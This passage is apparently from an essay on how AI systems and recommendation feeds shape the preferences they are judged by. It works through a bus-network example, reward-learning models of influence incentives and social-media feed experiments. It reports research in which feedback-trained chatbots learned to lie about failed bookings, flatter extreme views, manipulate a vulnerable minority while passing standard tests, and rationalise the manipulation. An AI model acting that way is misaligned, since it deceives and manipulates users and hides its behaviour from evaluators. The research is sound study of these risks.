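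This also helps with the objection that adapting is often reasonable. Nussbaum's example, which Terlazzo discusses, is a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird and so avoids a lifetime of frustration. Some philosophers go further and argue that adaptive preferences are fully rational whenever the person would endorse them on reflection. They may well be right, but the fact that adapting is reasonable for someone does not show that others treated her well. For example, a passenger may be wise to stop wanting a bus that will never come, but the council would still be wrong to cite her contentment as a reason for having cancelled it.

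### Removing options and changing minds

AI systems can produce endogenous preferences by two routes, and the tests do not suit both equally well.

On the first route, a system changes people's options, or what they think their options are, and they adjust. The planning software that removed the bus stops is an example. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe a similar response to the loss of privacy, in which people want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to. They call this *digital resignation*, regard it as a rational response to surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

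Unlike the fox, these people still want what they have given up on. A benchmark that counts how many users click "accept" can't distinguish resigned users from satisfied ones, but a survey that asks what they would like can still find the wish for control. The survey won't find that wish once people have stopped wanting control, or if they grew up without it. Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus services and saw nothing bad in this, because they had never known anything else.

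On the second route, a system changes people's opinions while their options stay the same. This is persuasion, which Elster's theory was not designed for. In his account, adaptation starts within the person, as relief from the frustration of wanting what she can't have. He treated deliberate manipulation by others as a separate problem that one could condemn "out of hand". In *The Market and the Forum* he also set aside Schumpeter's manipulated voters, because they blurred his contrast between adding up preferences and transforming them. The influence of a chatbot trained on approval fits neither category well. It is not adaptation, because it comes from outside the person, and it may not be deliberate manipulation, because nobody has to intend it and some of it may just be good advice.

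Adaptation and persuasion call for different checks. If people have adapted to a missing option, restoring it can show whether they want it again. Persuasion doesn't remove an option, so the check has to cover whether the chatbot's claims were true, what it left out, and whether people would keep their new opinion if they knew both.

### One resident, seven tests

Suppose Maria, who used to prefer the old network, now tells the council's pollster that she prefers the new one. In the first version, the planning software has already closed her stop. She was annoyed for some months, and now she says she never much liked going into town. In the second version, the council has not yet chosen between the networks. The chatbot has told her, correctly, that the average journey would be faster on the new one, but has not mentioned that several estates, including hers, would lose a stop.

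In the table, "yes" means that her new preference meets the condition and the test raises no objection to it.

| Condition | Her stop has closed | The chatbot has persuaded her |
|---|---|---|
| She is free to choose otherwise | No | Yes |
| Her ranking did not flip when the options changed | No | Does not apply |
| She would accept the preference if she saw how it arose | Uncertain | Uncertain |
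| It did not bypass her judgement and leave her stuck with it | Probably yes | Yes |
| It does not rely on a cause she cannot be aware of | No | Probably yes |
| It does not fit Khader's definition of an adaptive preference | Depends on whether she needs the bus | Probably yes |
| She had adequate options | Depends on what transport remains | Yes |

In the first version, Khader's test and Elster's can easily give different results. If Maria has a car and went into town only for the cinema, losing the bus does not threaten her basic flourishing, so Khader would not object. Elster still would, because she changed her mind as a result of losing the old network. Suppose instead that she needs the bus to reach her doctor, and that she knowingly decided to make the best of things by learning to like staying at home. Elster would call this character planning, and Colburn would find nothing covert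 in it. Khader's definition may well apply, because Maria has come to prefer a life without proper access to medical care. Khader's test helps to establish whether Maria needs help, while Elster's is closer to what the council needs to know about its poll, which is whether her approval is independent of the decision being judged.

Mele's test is the most lenient in the first version. Maria's change of heart bypassed her judgement, but she is probably not stuck with it, since reopening the stop might be enough to bring back the old want. This verdict seems reasonable for Maria, who is nothing like a victim of brainwashing, but it is less helpful to the council because the poll took place while the stop was closed.

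In the second version, Maria's preference passes most of the tests. She is free to choose either network, she weighed a true fact, and she can change her mind tomorrow. Her preference would pass Elster's test of freedom to do otherwise even if the chatbot had lied to her, because that test detects only wants that come from necessity. Only Christman's test depends on what the chatbot left out. Her preference fails that test if she would be angry to learn about her stop.

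She might also be indifferent, if the chatbot has taught her to judge networks by their average journey time. Her preference would then pass Christman's test unless somebody could show that the chatbot had also inhibited her reflection. The tests therefore detect adaptation fairly well but are weakest at detecting persuasion that changes how people judge what they later learn.

To address adaptation, the council could follow Elster's 1982 suggestion to let people try alternatives without committing themselves and to give more weight to those who have experienced both. It could reopen Maria's stop for three months and then poll her estate again. Elster thought that people who kept switching between ways of life would be better informed but have less character, a risk that hardly applies to a temporary bus stop. The trial would have to come soon, because passengers who have bought cars may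 not go back to the bus, even if they would never have given it up by choice.

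## How a preference score behaves when the system moves the preferences

The council can reopen Maria's stop and ask her again, but it can't do the same for every resident and every opinion. For the city as a whole, it will usually have a single score, such as the distance between what residents want and what the system does. That score improves by the same amount whether the system changes to match what residents want or residents come to want what the system already does.

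### A mismatch that shrinks by itself

The numbers in this example are invented. Put transport policy on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means a stop near every home and 100 means the fastest possible average journey. The city's planning software and chatbot both favour 70, and the average resident starts at 40. Each month the chatbot moves residents 5% of the remaining distance towards 70. If $a$ is the system's position, $b_n$ the public's position after $n$ months, and $k = 0.05$ the monthly share, then

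$$b_{n+1} = b_n + k(a - b_n), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a - b_n = 30(0.95)^n.$$

The mismatch falls from 30 points at the start to 19.9 after eight months and 14.6 after fourteen because the public moves toward the system, which stays at 70. Anyone who saw only the score would conclude that the system had moved toward the public and halved the gap in little more than a year.

If this went on, residents would end up agreeing with the system completely. That is unlikely, because they also talk to their neighbours and wait for buses, and the effects of persuasion can fade. So suppose that something also pulls them back towards 40, by a share $r = 0.10$ of their distance from it each month. Opinion then settles where the two pulls balance:

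$$b^* = \frac{ka + 40r}{k + r} = \frac{3.5 + 4}{0.15} = 50.$$

The measured mismatch is now 20, although the system is 30 points from what residents would have wanted without it. Multiplying the measured mismatch by $(k+r)/r$, which is 1.5 here, gives the true mismatch.

This factor equals $1 + k/r$, so the council needs to know only the ratio of the two pulls. But a reading of 20 could occur with any ratio. If the chatbot has no effect, the true mismatch is 20, and if it pulls as hard as everything else combined, the true mismatch is 40.

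Even with a series of polls, the council could not correct the score without other information about the chatbot's effect. If it had polled from the start, it would have seen opinion rise from 40 to 50 and could have calculated $k + r$ from the speed of the rise. It could then work out $k$ and $r$ separately, provided that residents would otherwise have stayed at 40. But the polls would show exactly the same curve if the chatbot had no effect and residents had moved to 50 because they tried the faster buses and liked them. In that case, multiplying by 1.5 would exaggerate the mismatch.

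The bias would matter less if the council only wanted to compare systems and they all had the same ratio $k/r$, since every score would shrink by the same factor. In practice, the bias favours the more influential system. Suppose a neighbouring city has software at 62 and no chatbot, and its residents stay at 40. Its mismatch of 22 is worse than the first city's measured mismatch of 20, even though the first city's true mismatch is 30.

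Kanwal and Tran would limit the influence itself, with one cap on the total shift over a period and another on any single step. In the version of the example without a pull back, the system would reach a total cap of five points in the fourth month. But they measure the shift against a reference course that preferences might otherwise have taken, so a developer would still need an estimate of that course, which the polls do not provide.

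### Retraining on opinions the system has changed

Developers usually respond to a mismatch by retraining on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. A bank, for example, may judge that a borrower is likely to default and charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result when somebody uses a model with settings $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the model's error. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that it helps to produce:

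$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on those data would give the same model.

Stability doesn't show that the system has found out what people want. Suppose that in the city without a pull back, the developer retrains after eight months and moves the system to match opinion, which has reached 50.1. The mismatch drops to zero and stays there, so further retraining changes nothing, but residents are ten points from where they began. If the developer had waited longer, the system and opinion would have matched at a higher number, and that result would have been just as stable.

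Retraining works much better when there is a pull back. If the developer always waits for opinion to settle and then moves the system to it, the system's distance from 40 shrinks to a third each time, from 30 to 10 to 3.3 to 1.1. Retraining can therefore undo a system's influence as long as something independent of the system keeps acting on opinion. (Only this version really fits Perdomo and colleagues' framework, which assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever somebody uses it. Without the pull back, the result depends on history.)

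*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that the data a stable model induces cannot show that the model is not optimal. This is a weak guarantee for the council, because the data most likely to refute the system are data it did not help produce.

Performative optimality can be worse. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as their example, and the same mathematics describes a feed that predicts whether residents will like posts praising the new buses. Let $X$ be $+1$ for people in the centre, who tend to like such posts, and $-1$ for people on the estates, who tend not to. The feed predicts a like with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$. Its prediction also affects what people see, and so what they come to like, which makes the true probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. Here $\mu$ is the groups' natural difference and $\varepsilon$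 is the strength of the feed's influence. With squared error as the measure, the two solutions are

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1 - \varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. Without any influence, 70% of people in the centre would like the posts. The stable feed predicts 75%, which is exactly right because its own influence has added five percentage points. The optimal feed predicts 83% when the true rate is 77%. Its average error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because it has pushed the two groups further apart and made each person's reaction easier to predict.

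Perdomo and colleagues also prove that if the error measure meets certain conditions and the data do not respond too sharply to the model, retraining converges to a stable model, and stable and optimal models lie close together. But stability and optimality both judge a model on data it has influenced. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. The council would also need that case to correct its poll.

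### A reward function that changes with the person

The optimal feed in this example scores higher by changing people's preferences, although nobody specified this as a goal. A training objective has an *influence incentive* when changing people's preferences is part of the best-scoring behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a model for working out when such incentives arise.

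They start from the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step, called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a rule $\mathcal{T}$ for how actions change the state, and a reward function. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward over a number of steps called the *horizon*. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them:

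$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible state of the person's mind, and $R_\theta$ is how the person would rate any action while in that state of mind. The rule $\mathcal{T}$ now gives the chances of the next $\theta$ as well as the next outside state, so an action can change both the bus network and what a resident thinks of it. A person in one state of mind can rate actions the system takes when that person is in another. For example, someone sober can object to an action they would accept when drunk.

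In the model, $\theta$ includes preferences, beliefs and moods together, because current methods of learning from human feedback do not separate them. The model therefore treats a resident who has learned a true fact the same as one who has adopted a new standard.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Seeing a video turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone. In his natural state, he rates a step without a video at 10 and a step with one at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates a step without a video at −100 and a step with one at 100.

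No policy is best by both sets of ratings, which makes the case *normatively ambiguous*. Somebody has to choose which Bob's ratings count, and the paper compares several ways of choosing. Three of them resemble current training methods:

- **Real-time reward** rates each step by Bob's state of mind at that step. Recommendation systems that maximize total engagement over time do something similar, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.
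- **Initial reward** rates every step by Bob's state of mind at the start. A developer does roughly this by learning a person's preferences once and then training a system on them for a long time.
- **Final reward** rates every step by Bob's state of mind at the end. Standard chatbot training is closest to this, because people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them.

Over ten steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals are as follows.

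| Objective | Never show the videos | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 100 | 800 |
| Initial reward | 100 | −1,000 |
| Final reward | 100 | 1,000 |

With real-time reward, the system loses 100 on the first video and gains 100 on each one after that. Over $H$ steps it earns $100H - 200$ by always showing the videos and $10H$ by never showing them. Leaving Bob alone earns more over two steps, 20 to 0, but converting him earns more over three, 100 to 30, and that advantage keeps growing with $H$.

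Initial reward protects natural Bob, but if the system first learned his preferences after his conversion, it would show him videos forever and convert him again whenever he drifted back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning Bob's preferences periodically might not prevent lock-in, because converted Bob would ask for more videos.

Using initial reward doesn't always leave people unchanged, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he knows it would not make him happy. A system that follows his original wish pushes him into writing poetry and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate the life.

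Final reward gives the system the most freedom, because natural Bob's objections drop out of the total once the system has converted him. Even over a single step, showing a video scores 100 and leaving Bob alone scores 10. The council's poll has the same defect if the council waits until residents have spent a year with the chatbot to ask them whether the year went well.

### Can the numbers settle it?

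A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the ratings are right, converting Bob is best, since he has one bad step followed by nine good ones. This assumes that a rating of 100 from converted Bob is worth as much as a rating of 100 from natural Bob, which many philosophers and economists dispute. One might also say that natural Bob's rating was wrong, and that if a lifetime of conspiracy theories horrifies him, he should rate the first video at −1,000 or lower. But converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and there is no obvious point at which the two would stop.

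Carroll and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that any formula can decide the matter. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more nudges, even when she is tired. Her ratings, and how they change, are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of Bob's videos, but a rule based only on those ratings and changes must treat the two cases the same.

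Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe the combined preferences of a group. Then $\theta$ would stand for something like the democratic will, and choosing between real-time, initial and final reward would mean choosing when to hold the poll. The city also has a problem that Bob doesn't, because only some residents change their minds. Judging the network by the final poll lets those residents outvote the rest, while judging it by the first poll ignores anything people have learned since.

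### Why a shorter horizon does not remove the incentive

Bob's example suggests that training systems to look only one or two steps ahead would be an easy repair. Theorem 1 of the paper supports part of this idea. It covers a person with two possible states of mind, in a setting where each action's effect is certain and the change is permanent. The theorem compares the best average reward per step that the system could earn after changing the person, as the changed person rates it, with the best average it could earn without ever changing them, as the original person rates it. If the first average is higher by any fixed amount, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change the person, because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every step.

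The theorem's condition also implies that the danger is greatest where people want something difficult to provide and could learn to want something easy, because the system then has the most to gain from changing them. A transport system that can't afford to serve the estates is in this position. A system that can already satisfy people has little to gain from changing what they want.

A shorter horizon removes some influence, because some changes in preferences take many steps to bring about and others take many steps to increase the reward. But it also leaves out long-term harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a high reward at once but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait lowers the total reward. YouTube explored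 longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to learn how to make users addicted.

No horizon length removes the incentive to influence preferences in every case. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence raises the score only at horizons of six to fifteen steps. Under final reward, one step is enough to create the incentive, as Bob's case shows.

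### Influence without intention

These results don't require a system to want anything or have a plan. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it has such an effect, whatever the reason.

Some researchers define an influence incentive so broadly that an objective can create one even when people's preferences make no difference to the score. For example, if an objective rewards only randomness, the best policy is to act at random, and those actions may happen to change people's preferences. Other researchers say there is an incentive only if changing people helps the system score higher. This narrower definition is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether more training will make the influence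 stronger. The broader one is more relevant to the council, because its poll is biased whenever $k$ is above zero, and the system in the invented example had no objective and simply stayed at 70 while it kept talking.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three easily confused conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the training method could learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the trained system does it. A system may therefore show no influence on preferences for years, then begin to influence them after a developer changes the training method, even though the objective stays the same.

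Krueger and colleagues produced this result in small experiments. In one, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. They set the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should never have cooperated, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, because copies that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have the best results when the selection came. A company that tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best monthly figures applies a similar kind of selection, which works even if no version has a goal.

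A different learning method failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time because it did not separate the reward for its current choice from the reward for having made the same choice one round earlier. A developer who sets a system to optimize only one step ahead can't assume it will do so.

### What trained recommenders have done

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, designed so that users always became more interested in the topic of the article at the top of the page, and measured how much the training method added to this effect. Recommenders that went through the selection process became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those from the selection process had also changed their users more than equally accurate ones without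 it. Below 60%, the recommenders from the selection process had changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each recommender between separate groups of users, so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the cooperation experiment but not on the news site.

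In the same simulation, users who disliked what they saw came back less often, and after a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left. Losing dissatisfied users can also raise a score without the system getting better. If 60 of a chatbot's 100 users approve of it and 20 of the others leave, its approval rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises a related concern that if people choose chatbots that suit their politics, their feedback can push the models further apart. Each model could then score well with the users it has kept. A poll of all residents avoids this problem because it includes people who have left, whom a thumbs-up button misses.

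*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ranking of two recommenders can reverse depending on which preferences are used to score them. Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer, and who became more predictable if they acquired certain tastes. They trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The long-term recommender moved users towards a taste that was easy to serve. It scored higher than the short-term one by users' current preferences (7.49 against 5.71), but much lower by the preferences they had at the start (−0.08 against 1.99).

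The short-term recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The researchers penalized a third version for moving users away from their initial preferences and from an estimate of how their preferences would have drifted naturally. This version scored 5.28 on current preferences and 6.21 on initial ones. A company that compared the three on engagement alone would have ranked it last.

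The researchers chose a setting in which the system could score higher by changing people's preferences, and they say that real settings may differ. People may also have good reasons to move on from their initial preferences, so those preferences are not necessarily the right standard. The simulation does show that a system trained with a standard method will learn, without being instructed to, to influence preferences when it has an incentive, and that this will count as success under the engagement score.

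### What trained chatbots have done

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to report that failed flight bookings had succeeded, and to agree strongly with whatever political view a user's question implied, however extreme.

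These two behaviours, deceiving the user about a fact and flattering an opinion the user already has, gain approval without changing what anybody wants. A third setting comes closer to an influence incentive. Simulated users who were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot whether they should. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but it contains the full feedback loop, in which the chatbot changed what users chose and then received better ratings from the users it had changed.

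The researchers also varied how many users could be won over by harmful answers. Even when only 2% could, the chatbot learned to recognize them from clues about their character and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An opinion poll would probably miss the problem too, because a sample of 1,000 residents would include about 20 of the people affected, and they would say they were satisfied.

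Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it sometimes improved the test results. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about the booking but talked users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This is arguably a shift from deceiving people towards changing what they want.

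When Williams and colleagues let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it also described manipulating the user for the user's own good. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, so it is poor evidence of good or bad intent. The ratings had selected for the harmful behaviour, and the justifications may have been a by-product.

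The main weakness of these experiments is that other language models played the users. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, because training on longer ones was unstable. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues that used real people. It found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead their evaluators about factual and programming questions, which supports the claim about deception more than the claim about preferences.

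Later work has mostly extended the same two lines. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences and warned that people's preferences could increasingly reflect such models' output. It left open whether real audiences would produce the same result, since they can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. In terms of the bus example, outside knowledge is part of $r$, and a simulated audience may have too little of it.

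*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) returns to Williams and colleagues' mixed population of users to examine whether training on satisfaction changes how well a model distinguishes users who are at fault in a dispute from those who are not, or just makes it more willing to endorse people in general. The title suggests the second. Endorsing everyone more readily would be a different failure from targeting a vulnerable 2%, and probably easier to detect, because an ordinary test user would see it too. The paper also cites 2026 work by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which training a model to be warm made it more likely to agree with users' factual errors in emotional conversations.

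The problem seems milder in systems in actual use. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts users' ratings for use in training. They gave it 360 artificial prompts designed to invite answers that could distort a user's beliefs or values. It sometimes chose a potentially distorting answer when a better one was available, but it had no strong tendency to do so, and it favoured these answers less than would be expected from users' own ratings. They suspect the remaining problem arises because ratings record how satisfied people are at the time, not how the conversation affects them later.

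The incentive is well established in theory and in simulation, but none of these studies shows a deployed system raising its own score by changing what real people want. The size of the bias in a real poll depends on $k$ and $r$, and neither can be estimated from simulated users.

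## What recommendation feeds do to political attitudes

To measure how a feed influences real people, researchers have to change what some of them see and compare their opinions with everyone else's. The large experiments of this kind seem to conflict. On Facebook and Instagram, changing the feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X, it moved some opinions by about five percentage points, but only when the researchers switched the algorithm on.

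### How a feed can change what people think

Users of X can choose between a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow, and an algorithmic one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared what the same person would see in each. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed.

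The algorithm ranks posts higher if they attract reactions. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm also adds posts from strangers and demotes posts from news organizations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), while liberal posts made up about a third of both feeds. The participants, 46% of whom were Democrats, therefore still saw nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news also became less visible on Facebook.

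Suppose the local paper in the bus example reports that several estates will lose their stops, while an activist posts a funny video about how slow the old buses were. If the video gets more reactions, residents will see more of it and less of the report, although nobody decided to hide the report. Some residents will follow the activist and see the activist's later posts in either feed.

One user's reactions can also change what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a news list in which each click makes an article more popular and a "highlight", similar to a like or a share, can add a large bonus. People with more extreme views highlight more often. If the bonus is large and each political side has its own ranking, the articles these people prefer rise to the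 top, and moderates on their side read more of them. An experiment with human participants supported this prediction, but it measured clicks and did not measure whether participants changed their minds.

### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran their main experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. In the final survey, which 4,965 people completed, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

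This let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. The table gives each group's average result at the end, in percent.

| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched off |
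|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also led to a 5.5-point rise in the view that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, and a 7.4-point rise in negative views of the Ukrainian president. Switching it off had no measurable effect on any of the three.

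Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. A poll about party loyalty would therefore not have reflected the algorithm's influence, but a poll about which problems the government should tackle first would have. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, with very little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure.

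### Why switching off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry mainly to the accounts people follow. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. If both groups had then viewed a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm.

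If these people went back to the chronological feed, they would keep seeing posts from the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Most other participants had used the algorithmic feed before the study began, so they presumably already followed accounts they had found that way. If so, switching off the algorithm would have left much of its influence in place.

The invented figures from the previous section show how large an effect this could hide. There, the system's steady pull towards 70 holds residents' opinion at 50 instead of 40, so its full effect is ten points. Suppose the city switches the system off, but the accounts residents have come to follow keep up half the pull. After two months opinion will have fallen only to 49.1, a change that most surveys would miss. Even if nothing kept up the pull, opinion would still be at 48.1, because people take time to drift back. By contrast,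 switching the system on for people at 40 would move them 5% of the way to 70, or 1.5 points, in the first month alone.

The table fits this explanation. All of its groups ended with similar opinions except the one that stayed off the algorithm throughout. Within seven weeks, newcomers to the algorithm seem to have reached about the same opinions that established users already held.

The direct evidence about which accounts people followed is more limited, because only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names. The gap between 8.0% and 11.7% is therefore about ten people. The researchers also did not take the newly exposed group off the algorithm again to see whether their opinions lasted.

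The asymmetry might also reflect differences between the two starting groups. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they could not adjust for personality, and people who like to control what they see might react differently to an algorithm.

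An equal effect of two or three points in each direction would also fit both results on the Trump investigations. For switching on, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The published figures for switching off are compatible with a fall of up to about 3.6 points.

The asymmetry is clearer when the researchers combine all their questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching on moved this index by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching off probably lowered it by no more than about 0.03. I therefore think the asymmetry is probably real, but I am less sure of its cause.

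### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Gauthier and colleagues report that the change had no detectable effect on the users' polarization or political attitudes.

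*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which kept the algorithm but made it show 23,377 Facebook users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, such sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, so they would probably have detected a shift as large as the one on X.

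Both experiments took something away from people who already used the platform. They are good evidence that a few months of a different feed would not have changed these users' politics much, but they cannot show what years of the old feed had already done. The results would be the same whether the old feed had never affected users' politics or had effects that persisted after the change. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier use. They also warn that adding like-minded content might increase polarization more than removing it reduces polarization, and say they chose removal for ethical reasons.

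Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that people who had joined Facebook recently responded more than long-standing users, as they might have if earlier exposure explained the null result. This counts against a lasting effect, but the check was exploratory, and even fairly new users may have followed many accounts by the time the experiment began.

Facebook's feed may also have had less political influence because political content made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw there, while about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political. The studies also measured different attitudes, and opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are probably easier to change than feelings about the parties, which did not change on X either.

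Only an experiment that gives the feed to people who have not had it can distinguish a feed with weak effects from one with lasting effects. Such people are hard to find on a platform that nearly everyone already uses, which makes it much harder to work out what the public would have wanted without the feed.

### Changing the posts themselves

Switching to a chronological feed removes the algorithm but leaves the posts of everyone a person follows. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) instead tested changes to the posts shown in an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X with a browser extension that rearranged their feed. A language model identified posts that expressed several forms of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week,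 the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, and each group had its own control group.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0, very cold, to 100, very warm. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.17 to 4.79). About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

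In this experiment, showing people fewer hostile posts did change how they felt. The extension demoted hostile posts from all accounts, including those the participant followed, so the result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' explanation. The results also hint at the difference that Nyhan and colleagues suspected between adding and removing content, but the intervals are too wide to establish it. Participants in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their controls, while those in the second saw only 23% more, yet the two effects were about the same size. Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurements the day after the experiment ended, so they do not know how long the effects lasted.

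A longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees.

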